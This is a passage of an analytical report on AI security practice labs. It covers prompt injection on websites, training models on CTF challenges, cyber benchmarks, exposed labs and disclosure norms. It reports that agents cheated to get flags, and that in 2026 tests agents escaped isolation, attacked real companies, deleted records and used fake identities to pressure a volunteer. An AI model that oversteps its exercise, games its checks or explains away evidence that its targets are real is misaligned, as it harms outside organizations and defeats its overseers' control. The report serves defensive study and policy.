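These cases are limited evidence of what beginners can do, because someone with Rehberger's years of experience may succeed where a person with one weekend of lab practice would fail. Willison also doesn't say in his account how Rehberger learned, so these discoveries can't be attributed to labs.

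Reporting the flaws led to some fixes, including one for the coding agent Amp. But Willison found an "alarming number of cases" in which the maker still hadn't fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. In most of these cases, it seemed that a fix would have made the product much less useful. Rehberger then published the flaws so that users could protect themselves, but this also informed attackers of flaws they could still exploit. A trained tester's value therefore depends partly on whether anyone acts on the report.

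Rehberger attacked Claude Code's automatic safety mode in 2026 by anticipating how the agent would go about an ordinary task, without ever telling it to do anything harmful (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*). The attack didn't depend on wording, so a lab that taught only persuasive phrases would prepare people poorly to find a flaw like that.

### Prompt injection on the open web

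In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on ordinary websites. The data came from an archive of two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The researchers first searched for known patterns. Many early matches were harmless examples in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles, and the researchers used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches.

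Some of the real injections were malicious, but SecurityWeek reports that others were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to improve search rankings, or helpful guidance for AI systems. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, that increase could be a few pages or thousands.

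Most of these uses would have taken little skill. But Google searched for known patterns, a method that works best on unoriginal attacks, and it left out social media, so it may have missed more skilled attackers. Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to cut their costs.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found at least one attack with a clearer commercial purpose. Someone had put instructions in a web page to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, the first such case the group had seen. This takes more planning than a prank because the attacker has to consider where a company relies on AI to make a decision. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says Unit 42 counted 22 techniques in its March 2026 report. The variety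 suggests that attackers were experimenting, but not necessarily that they were skilled.

The injections often don't work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that even smaller models followed them at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and less often when the input preserved the page's structure.

Labs teach the basic method behind these attacks, as in the course exercise with the web-page summary. But the articles that kept appearing in Google's search explain the same idea, so most of these attackers probably didn't need a lab to learn it.

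A lab would be more useful for testing an injection until it works. In OpenA2A's lab trial, 86% of the attacks worked on the weakest agent, so people who had practiced there might expect to succeed more than 8% of the time against a small model. The low rate weakly suggests that most people who planted injections on the web hadn't practiced much, or had practiced on models unlike the ones in the study. Labs can also help attackers who have never used one, since some attackers present harmful requests to AI models as CTF exercises.

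## Do practice labs train AI systems to attack?

AI agents can practice in labs too. Developers have already used hundreds of old CTF challenges to make AI models better at breaking into software. The break-even formula doesn't account for all of this effect, because anyone can copy a published model.

### How a captured flag becomes training data

A CTF challenge suits this kind of training because a program can check each attempt. The developer starts a fresh copy of the challenge and gives an agent its description. The agent runs commands, reads the results and tries again until it submits a flag or runs out of turns. The developer can use attempts that produce a correct flag in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of these attempts. In reinforcement learning, a correct flag earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the actions that led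 to it.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They took 658 challenges from the archive of pwn.college, a teaching site developed by Arizona State University, after excluding three that overlapped with their tests. An expert can need an hour to get one challenge running, so they had a language model write the set-up files, and 98% of the resulting labs consistently passed their checks. Two AI models solved 274 of the challenges, and the researchers trained Qwen3 on up to two successful attempts at each, 486 in all.

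The same group also created training data without any labs. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 write-ups, the solutions that players publish after a contest. One language model played the contestant. Another, which could see the write-up, invented the computer's replies and sometimes gave a hint. This produced 9,464 simulated attempts. The researchers left out write-ups from the contests used in their tests.

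| Test (not used in training) | Qwen3-32B before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, 91 school-level challenges | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench, 192 university-level challenges | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench, 40 professional challenges | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

After training on CTF-Dojo, the model solved about 103 of the 323 challenges, up from 71. Half of the gain came from the easiest set. Two smaller Qwen3 models gained 5.6 percentage points each. Cyber-Zero did slightly better overall but needed almost 20 times as many examples. A working lab therefore seems to make each example more useful without being essential. Taking every lab offline would not stop this kind of training as long as the write-ups stayed online.

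Some of the gain may come from learning to operate the agent software rather than learning to hack. In the Cyber-Zero study, a small model specialized for coding scored 0% on InterCode-CTF before training and 46.2% afterward. A related general-purpose model of the same size scored 34.1% without that training, so the coding model's initial 0% probably understated its security knowledge.

Later teams have reported larger gains. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 1,000 walkthroughs more than doubled its score on a penetration-testing benchmark, to 72.72%. In *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), a seven-person team reported training three open-weight models on material that included 9,312 CTF environments. The models gained an average of 23.76 points on CyberGym, a test that uses past flaws in real programs, and 10.49 points on CTF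 tests. CTF environments made up about a tenth of the team's security environments, so they may not account for most of the gain.

Large companies can afford reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in which an agent receives a real program with a known bug and must create an input that triggers it. The agent earns the reward only if the program crashes in the same way and at the same place as in the original bug report. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training reinforces the better ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others, so Xiaomi drops the task. A model therefore can't learn from a practice lab it always solves if it is trained this way.

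### Do published solutions teach models or give away the answers?

An agent can get a correct flag without carrying out the intended attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Depending on the benchmark, agents got only 62% to 87% of the flags through a demonstrated attack. In other cases, for example, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, or the agent worked it out without attacking anything. Milner and colleagues point out that the same problem affects training, because CTF-Dojo also checked only the flag. If the audit's range applied to CTF-Dojo's 486 examples, about 63 to 185 of them would teach something other than the intended attack.

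Xiaomi had a similar problem with its coding tasks, where its models sometimes earned the reward by downloading a published fix instead of writing their own. The company blocked access to these fixes and had a separate agent search for remaining loopholes. In the final training run, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts.

Models can also remember answers from their original training, which covers much of the public internet. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only the challenge descriptions and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of challenges from picoCTF, the school contest that InterCode-CTF draws on. No model gave an exact flag from the NYU set. Milner and colleagues also found that models rarely recited flags from memory. Reviewers judged that the models had derived 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, and had remembered nine.

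Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, tested agents in five live contests, whose solutions nobody had published yet. The agents solved 6.3% of those challenges, compared with 14.4% of the NYU set, though the live challenges may simply have been harder. In a second test, giving an agent web search raised its score on the NYU set from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 cases of cheating, including 63 in which the agent copied the flag directly. When the researchers told agents not to use anything they already knew about a challenge, the number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That instruction may also have discouraged some legitimate use of general knowledge.

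*AICrypto* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that did not. Models tended to do worse on the ones with solutions, perhaps because organizers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges.

Cyber-Zero is still the best evidence that write-ups teach usable methods, because its gains came on contests whose write-ups the researchers had excluded. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues also tried write-ups as hints, with the flags removed. Six models solved an average of 217 of 658 challenges with the hints, up from 168 without them, although only 150 challenges had a matching write-up. This shows that the write-ups contain useful methods, but a model that reads a hint for one challenge hasn't necessarily learned anything it can use on the next.

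Public solutions therefore probably raise AI systems' ability somewhat and inflate their scores on old public challenges by more than that. A solution that a lab maker publishes can become training material, as well as the last resort for stuck learners that OWASP describes.

### From practice targets to benchmarks

A practice target with an automatic check can also serve as an exam. XBOW, a company that makes an AI hacking tool, published 104 small web applications with planted flaws and hidden flags, which are effectively practice labs. *Mako* (2026) counts 45 easy, 51 medium and 8 hard applications, and notes that testers can change the flag for every run. Changing the flag prevents a model from reciting one it has memorized, though the model may still remember how to solve the challenge.

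In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran an ordinary coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, on all 104 targets. It solved 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a larger budget, but it would have solved 89 of the 104 (86%) within GPT-5's spending limit. Software designed for penetration testing beat the plain agent by 9.6 percentage points with GPT-5 and 5.2 with GPT-5.2. Adding security instructions to the plain agent's prompt made GPT-5 do worse. On these targets, newer models improved results more than specialized software did.

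CyberGym is closer to real work. It contains 1,507 flaws that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, found in real programs and developers have since patched. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that the best agents scored only about 20% when the test came out. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now report more than 90%.

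The surrounding software mattered more here. In July 2026 Tencent reported that its own system, running the model GLM-5.1, solved 84.0% of the CyberGym tasks. Zhipu AI, which makes the model, had scored 68.7% with it in Claude Code, a general coding agent. In Tencent's system, a manager agent assigns stages of the work to other agents, keeps track of failed ideas and checks that the agents are still pursuing the right bug. The 15.3-point difference may not be entirely due to this design. Tencent gave its agents the compiled program and a debugger, while Xiaomi notes that CyberGym normally provides only the program's source code. Tencent also discarded and reran 127 attempts in which agents had looked up forbidden information online.

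Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* found that agent software had an even larger effect. It tested 25 combinations of agent and model on 257 challenges, and the same model's score could vary by more than 40 points depending on the agent. On tasks that required finding unknown flaws, 13 of the 25 combinations scored zero. Those combinations used models from early 2026 or before, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the zeros are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

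High scores also need checking. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a run in which GLM-5.3 scored 85.3%. The score fell to 78.8% when they required each input to trigger the intended bug rather than a different one. They also found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks.

Several of these tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 100% on Cybench, compared with 17.5% in 2025 for the Qwen3 model trained on CTF-Dojo. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. CyberGym's developers and others have since built a harder test, ExploitGym, which Anthropic says contains 898 already patched flaws.

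### A test on a real network

A high score on practice targets would matter less if the skill didn't carry over to real systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The network had about 8,000 hosts (connected machines) in 12 subnets. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They gave several AI agents the same kind of computer and scored the agents on their first ten hours. One agent was the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent creates other agents for particular tasks and a separate module checks their findings.

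The score rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult attacks. This table shows the top professional and four of the AI entries:

| Entrant | Place out of 15 | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
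| CyAgent, a simpler hacking agent, with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The study also reports that an AI agent can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

ARTEMIS could investigate many machines at once, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to load its page. But it struggled with tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface. It missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, and it reported more false findings than they did. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was apparently noticing where to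 look rather than carrying out the attack.

The study shows that AI agents could find real flaws on a large network in 2025, using models that are now well out of date. Real intruders would have had a harder time, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests also usually last one or two weeks.

None of this shows how much practice labs contributed to the agents' skill. Lin and colleagues used commercial models without training them further. The models' original training data probably included CTF write-ups, but also textbooks, manuals and a great deal of ordinary code. The study varied the software and the choice of model. With GPT-5, changing only the software raised the score from 19.4 to 53.2.

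The comparison also suggests that results on practice targets can be poor predictors of performance on real networks. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 45.9% in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. But on the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent with the same model. ARTEMIS's planning helped it keep track of the network's 8,000 hosts but was of little use on a challenge with a single host.

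Evidence from bug bounties is weaker. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues tested an open-source agent on 54 practice exercises, then had people who were not security professionals use it on real products. These users reported six bugs, but two were duplicates of earlier reports, one was rejected and one was marked as only informative.

### Who needs the public labs?

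Large AI companies don't need practice labs to train AI systems to attack. Xiaomi took its training tasks from OSS-Fuzz, which the company says offers tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports more than 13,000 security flaws among them by May 2025. *CyberForge* (2026) describes how to make new tasks by planting flaws in real projects, confirming that the flaws work and recording how capable models find them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its private attacker, without needing a public prompt-injection lab. Under Xiaomi's method, a model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so most beginners' labs would be useless for training a frontier model that way.

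Smaller teams have more to gain from practice labs. Zhuo and colleagues needed only 486 successful attempts for training, and they acknowledge that their approach lowers the technical barrier to training powerful hacking agents. Once someone publishes a trained model, nobody can recall the copies, as with ARTEX. But one more teaching lab would add little, because small teams can now use training environments published by Xiaomi, or Cyber-Zero, which needs only write-ups.

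How much a specially trained model helps an attacker also depends on what else the attacker could use. A small model trained on CTF challenges is still far behind the best commercial models. Many ARTEX users connected DeepSeek. A specially trained model would help them only if it were better than DeepSeek, or if they wanted to keep their requests off a company's servers.

Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. CyberGym's developers had GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects, where it found 22 confirmed flaws that were previously unknown. At the university, IT staff worked with the researchers to patch the flaws that the professionals and agents found. Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS partly because human testers are expensive and many organizations can't get the closed commercial tools. They add that the extra risk is minimal because similar tools are already available,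 an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe would set aside.

Finding more flaws will reduce break-ins only if repairs keep pace, and Kenna Security's figures show that for some products they didn't, even before AI agents could find flaws. An attacker with the same agent needs just one unrepaired flaw. Training a model to trigger bugs, as Xiaomi does, gives defenders proof that a bug exists, but someone still has to write the patch and install it.

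The evidence on AI practice labs in particular is indirect. CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges cover subjects such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Only 21 are about web applications, and no category is about attacking AI. Labs in which the learner extracts a secret from a chatbot would suit the same kind of training, because a program can easily check whether the secret is correct. But AI Goat has only nine flag challenges and Microsoft's labs have 12, which is very little training material compared with CTF-Dojo's 658.

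Researchers could measure the labs' effect by training copies of one open-weight model on the same amount of material. One copy would get only ordinary programming tasks, another would get programming tasks and practice labs, and a third would get programming tasks and write-ups. Each copy would then attack a closed replica of a company network and repair a second one. Lin and colleagues already plan to build replicas that other researchers can run. If the lab-trained copy became much better at breaking in but no better at repairs, that would be the clearest evidence yet that labs help attackers more, at least when training AI systems.

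## Can practice labs cause harm directly?

A practice lab can do harm even if nobody who trains in it commits a crime. If its owner leaves it open to the internet, intruders can use the planted flaws to take over the computer it runs on. AI agents can also attack real companies if a practice exercise isn't properly sealed off, as agents from four developers did in 2026.

### Labs left open to the internet

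In January 2026 the security company Pentera (2026) announced that intruders were exploiting training applications, including Juice Shop and DVWA, that large companies had left exposed in their cloud accounts. Pentera researcher Noam Yaffe chose ten well-known labs with flaws that let an attacker run programs on the host computer. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks*, Yaffe found features that identified each lab, such as its page title, then searched public catalogs of internet-connected machines. Of more than 10,000 raw results, 1,926 were live, vulnerable applications.

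Much of this was already public, because E.V.A. Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025) had reported the same 1,926 applications five months earlier.

Pentera says about 20% of the exposed systems showed signs of intrusion, but accounts differ on what that percentage covers. Yaffe's article in The Hacker News applies it to the whole set, which would mean about 385 applications. Help Net Security applies it only to copies of DVWA. E.V.A. found 616 of those, so about 123 would have shown signs of intrusion. The most common sign was a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Some copies also had hidden remote-control scripts. A student might have left those behind after an exercise, but no DVWA lesson calls for a cryptocurrency miner.

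The planted flaws alone would have given intruders little more than free use of a computer. The greater danger came from the cloud accounts, because a cloud machine often has an identity that lets it use other parts of its owner's account. E.V.A. Information Security tested 974 servers on the three largest clouds and obtained 94 sets of working credentials, about one for every ten servers. (Help Net Security reports 109 sets.) A copy of DVWA at Palo Alto Networks led to full control of one of the company's Amazon cloud accounts. At Cloudflare, another lab gave access to more than 300 storage areas. Both companies sell security products, and they fixed the problem before E.V.A. published its findings.

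Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about forgotten systems. Yaffe also picked labs that an attacker could use to take over a machine, so the results don't represent all labs. They also don't show how often users make this mistake, because nobody knows how many copies run safely on private machines.

### The same mistake with an AI lab

All the labs Pentera names are web labs, so its study doesn't show how many AI labs are exposed. If an exposed AI lab uses a commercial model, as Microsoft's playground labs do, and its owner pays for each request, a stranger could also run up the bill just by chatting with it.

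People look for access to AI models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that attackers stole one of its model keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR doesn't run a teaching lab, but a lab owner who leaves a key on an exposed machine faces the same risk.

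Live tools are a bigger risk than keys. If a learner connects a deliberately vulnerable agent to a real mailbox, anyone who can reach the agent may be able to send email in the learner's name. AI Goat avoids the risk from keys by running its model on the learner's machine. The course exercise described earlier avoids the risk from live tools by using tools that only print a message.

### AI agents that left the exercise

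When AI developers test a model on CTF challenges, they usually turn off the filters that block misuse in the public version, so safety depends heavily on keeping the model away from real systems.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported on July 16, 2026 that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models. It did not know whose agents they were.

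Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's isolation had failed during a hacking test, and that the agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

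The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and other cases soon came out:

| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | Internet access | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Blocked, but isolation failed | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI itself |
| OpenAI | Irregular, a testing company | Open by mistake | The owner of one website |
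| Anthropic | Irregular | Open by mistake | Three organizations, plus others in a fourth incident |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | One company |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | Three companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Open on purpose | An open-source project and several people |

One testing company's mistake affected four developers, so the four Irregular cases are not independent evidence of carelessness across the industry. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident involved exactly the same fault as Anthropic's, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). It gave Axios a similar explanation for Google's. Any of the four developers could still have checked the connection.

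Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another test, malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

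Less is known about the Meta and Google incidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that the model changed the other company's internal systems. Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies it entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google contacted the companies and says that Irregular has changed its testing. But *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google publicly confirmed the incidents.

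AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs, including nine of those 10. In the most serious run, the agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing the activity, but it had begun three days earlier.

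### Was it the isolation or the models?

McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, argues that OpenAI's incident was more about containment than a new kind of attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* blames AISI's lack of live monitoring and says the models' developers were not at fault.

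Anthropic largely agreed in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

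The new assessment also undercut the July report's most reassuring finding, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped on its own once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that test from various points, the model usually kept attacking. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The models may be better trained, or better at detecting tests.

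Anyone who runs an exercise can't rely on the agent to stay within it. They can control the network, however, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

### Private tests and public labs

None of these developers or testers reported that a student or a public teaching lab was involved. In the private tests, a frontier model carried out the attacks, whereas the AI in a teaching lab is usually the target. Each of the runs behind Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is not comparable to a beginner tricking AI Goat's shop assistant.

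The two can still overlap. OpenAI ran its test privately, but the test's code, ExploitGym, is public. Anyone can also set a capable agent to attack a copy of Juice Shop, much as TrustedSec did with smaller models. If the agent has open internet access, it may look for the answer elsewhere online. The danger then depends more on the agent and its connection than on what the lab teaches.

### How to run a lab safely

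Most precautions follow from these failures. A learner should run the lab on a private machine that accepts no outside connections, and should download it from its maker, since strangers' copies can hide a backdoor, as one copy of ARTEX did. If the lab has to run in the cloud, it should have its own account with no access to anything else. Yaffe found that owners often forgot labs set up for a short demonstration, so the machine should also be set to delete itself on a fixed date.

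Secrets in the lab should be fake, and tools such as email should be harmless stand-ins. When a lab needs a commercial model, its API key should have a low spending limit and stay outside the part that learners attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside testers to keep keys separate in this way, block the internet by default, and check the isolation before every test.

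An AI agent needs further limits. Anthropic recommends telling the agent which systems it may attack and instructing it not to use the internet, rather than just stating that it has no access. In several of the Irregular tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. Lab makers can avoid this by using domains that internet standards reserve for testing, which no company can own.

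The agent's task should also be solvable. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude they couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, a guide to a tool for AI hacking tests, recommends running a known solution first. A change to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, once made many such tests impossible to solve.

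Finally, the exercise should shut down automatically if the agent leaves it. OpenAI now alerts staff to severe cases and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, which is a long time for an agent to keep working. Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action first, then ends the task and alerts a person. But some monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. A small lab could use a simpler rule and stop the exercise whenever anything tries to connect to an address outside the lab.

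### Do these harms count against labs?

The exposed labs are mostly an argument against careless deployment. Yaffe writes that "the issue is not the applications themselves" but how organizations deploy and maintain them. DVWA's documentation has long included a warning to keep it off live web servers. Still, 334 of the 616 exposed copies that E.V.A. found had kept the default password, so a warning isn't enough for some users. Makers share the blame if their lab accepts outside connections by default.

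Careless deployment can cancel out a lab's benefits even if none of its learners are malicious. Let e be the share of learners who leave a copy exposed, and c the average harm from each exposed copy. The lab then does more harm than good when:

e × c > d × b × u_d

The right-hand side is the benefit per learner from the earlier break-even model. Suppose a fifth of learners do defensive work, the lab gives each of them a tenth of the training a defender needs, and one exposed copy does ten times as much harm as a fully trained defender prevents. With these invented numbers, the lab does more harm than good if more than one learner in 500 leaves a copy exposed.

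However, this harm is much easier to reduce than the harm from malicious learners. Removing attack exercises to hinder criminals may also leave defenders less well trained, but putting the lab in an empty cloud account, with fake secrets and no route to other systems, makes an exposed copy far less harmful without removing anything from the lesson.

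## What release rules would favor defenders?

A release rule favors defenders if it slows attackers more than it slows defenders. Security researchers have developed rules for publishing flaws in real products, and AI companies have added rules for access to their most capable models. Both kinds fit practice labs poorly, because a lab's maker puts the flaws there on purpose for learners to find.

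### The norms and what they assume

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes a flaw without telling the product's maker first. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, say the practice arose in the early 2000s, when software makers often stalled or even threatened to sue researchers. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker first. Some makers abuse this to delay publication, so many researchers set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, allows 90 days for a fix and then waits another 30 before publishing. It allows only seven days for a fix if attackers are already using the flaw.

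AI companies also use staged release, in which selected groups get a model before the public does. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. It said a general release would first require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. Under vetted access, by contrast, only approved users ever get the material.

| Norm | Who learns first | What it assumes |
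|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone at once | Publicity speeds up the fix, or users can protect themselves without one |
| Coordinated disclosure | The product's maker | The maker can write a fix, and users install it in time |
| Staged release | Selected groups, then the public | The first groups can use their head start to repair things |
| Vetted access | Approved users only | Someone can tell defenders from attackers |

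Kenna Security's data count against the first assumption, since publishing exploit code early didn't speed up repairs. They also raise doubts about the second, since organizations took 97 days to repair half of their systems even when the code came out after the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A wait of 30 or 45 days would leave most of the systems in Kenna's data exposed, though organizations repaired Google and Microsoft products much faster.

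In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, the security researcher Adam Caudill prefers to decide case by case whether to release a tool. He asks whether an attacker of average skill could manage without it, whether a patch exists, and whether users have had time to install it. He judges the release by its consequences, not the researcher's intentions. These questions don't always produce an answer. Caudill once published the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which could help victims recover their files but could also help the criminals fix their code. He still isn't sure that was right.

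### When a lab falls under disclosure rules

Disclosure rules don't apply to an invented shop, because its maker has no outside company to warn and no customers to protect. Happe and Cito found a similar case in AI research, where one team held back its code because disclosure was still under way, although it had tested the code only on an artificial network. Happe and Cito wonder whom the team could have been notifying.

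A lab falls under the rules when it copies a flaw that a live product still has. Changing the product's name doesn't exempt the lab if the same steps work on the original. If an AI practice lab connects to a commercial model and the solution is a jailbreak that still works on that model, publishing the solution discloses a flaw in the model, even though the lab's shop is fictional.

Waiting for a complete fix for prompt injection could mean waiting forever. But the general weakness is already public, and a lab might newly reveal only a particular way to exploit it, such as a tool that lets one product send data out. The product's maker can usually block that attack, so the lab's maker can report it and wait. If the disclosure deadline passes without a fix, a researcher like Rehberger can argue that users need a warning. A lab's maker has a weaker case for publishing, because learners can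 get the same lesson from a flaw that is already fixed.

### The reasons researchers give for release

Happe and Cito reviewed 15 prototypes that use language models for hacking. Thirteen came with some discussion of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten teams released their code. All of them gave much the same motive, that penetration tests are important but expensive.

The most common argument for publication, made in nine cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. Yet only three teams gave advice on detecting such attacks or built repair suggestions into their prototype. Other arguments were that the prototype wasn't good enough to be dangerous (three cases) and that attackers were already using language models (two cases). One team wrote in its ethics section that its system's small number of exploits limited the harm it could do, although it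 reported that the system fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks.

About half the papers described the isolated environment where the researchers ran their tests. Happe and Cito point out that this isolation usually protects the researchers' own systems and may not protect anyone else's. It offers no protection against a stranger who has downloaded the code.

Happe and Cito lean toward openness. They would report specific flaws privately but publish general hacking tools, as testers have long done. They accept that autonomous tools can do more damage, so they would have a person approve risky steps. That protects honest users from accidents, but a criminal can delete the approval step from open-source code. Happe and Cito also have a stake in the question, since three of the papers they reviewed were their own, all released in full.

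### Should advanced research go private?

Patrick Fussell, who leads the team at IBM that imitates attackers to test clients' defenses, thinks AI has upset the balance that made sharing new techniques worthwhile. Six years ago, someone who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, work out what went wrong and practice, which gave defenders time to prepare. Now a model trained on the published research can do much of that work.

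Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups while the basic material stays public. Researchers would consider their audience before publishing, instead of publishing by default. Fussell already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing all their code.

The essay contains no measurements, but Cyber-Zero's gains from write-ups support part of its argument. The gains also suggest that secrecy has limits, because the write-ups were already public. Keeping research private can protect only new techniques, and only until someone leaks them or an AI model works them out.

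Newcomers and security companies that rely on public research would lose the most. Defenders inside the groups would get earlier and fuller information than they do now, and professional attack teams like Fussell's would probably benefit too. But a company with no security staff is unlikely to be invited.

The argument points toward publishing beginners' labs, which teach the basic material that Fussell expects to stay public. If attackers can use a model instead of practicing, they have less use for a lab, but developers still have to learn what an agent should be allowed to do.

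### How vetted access works

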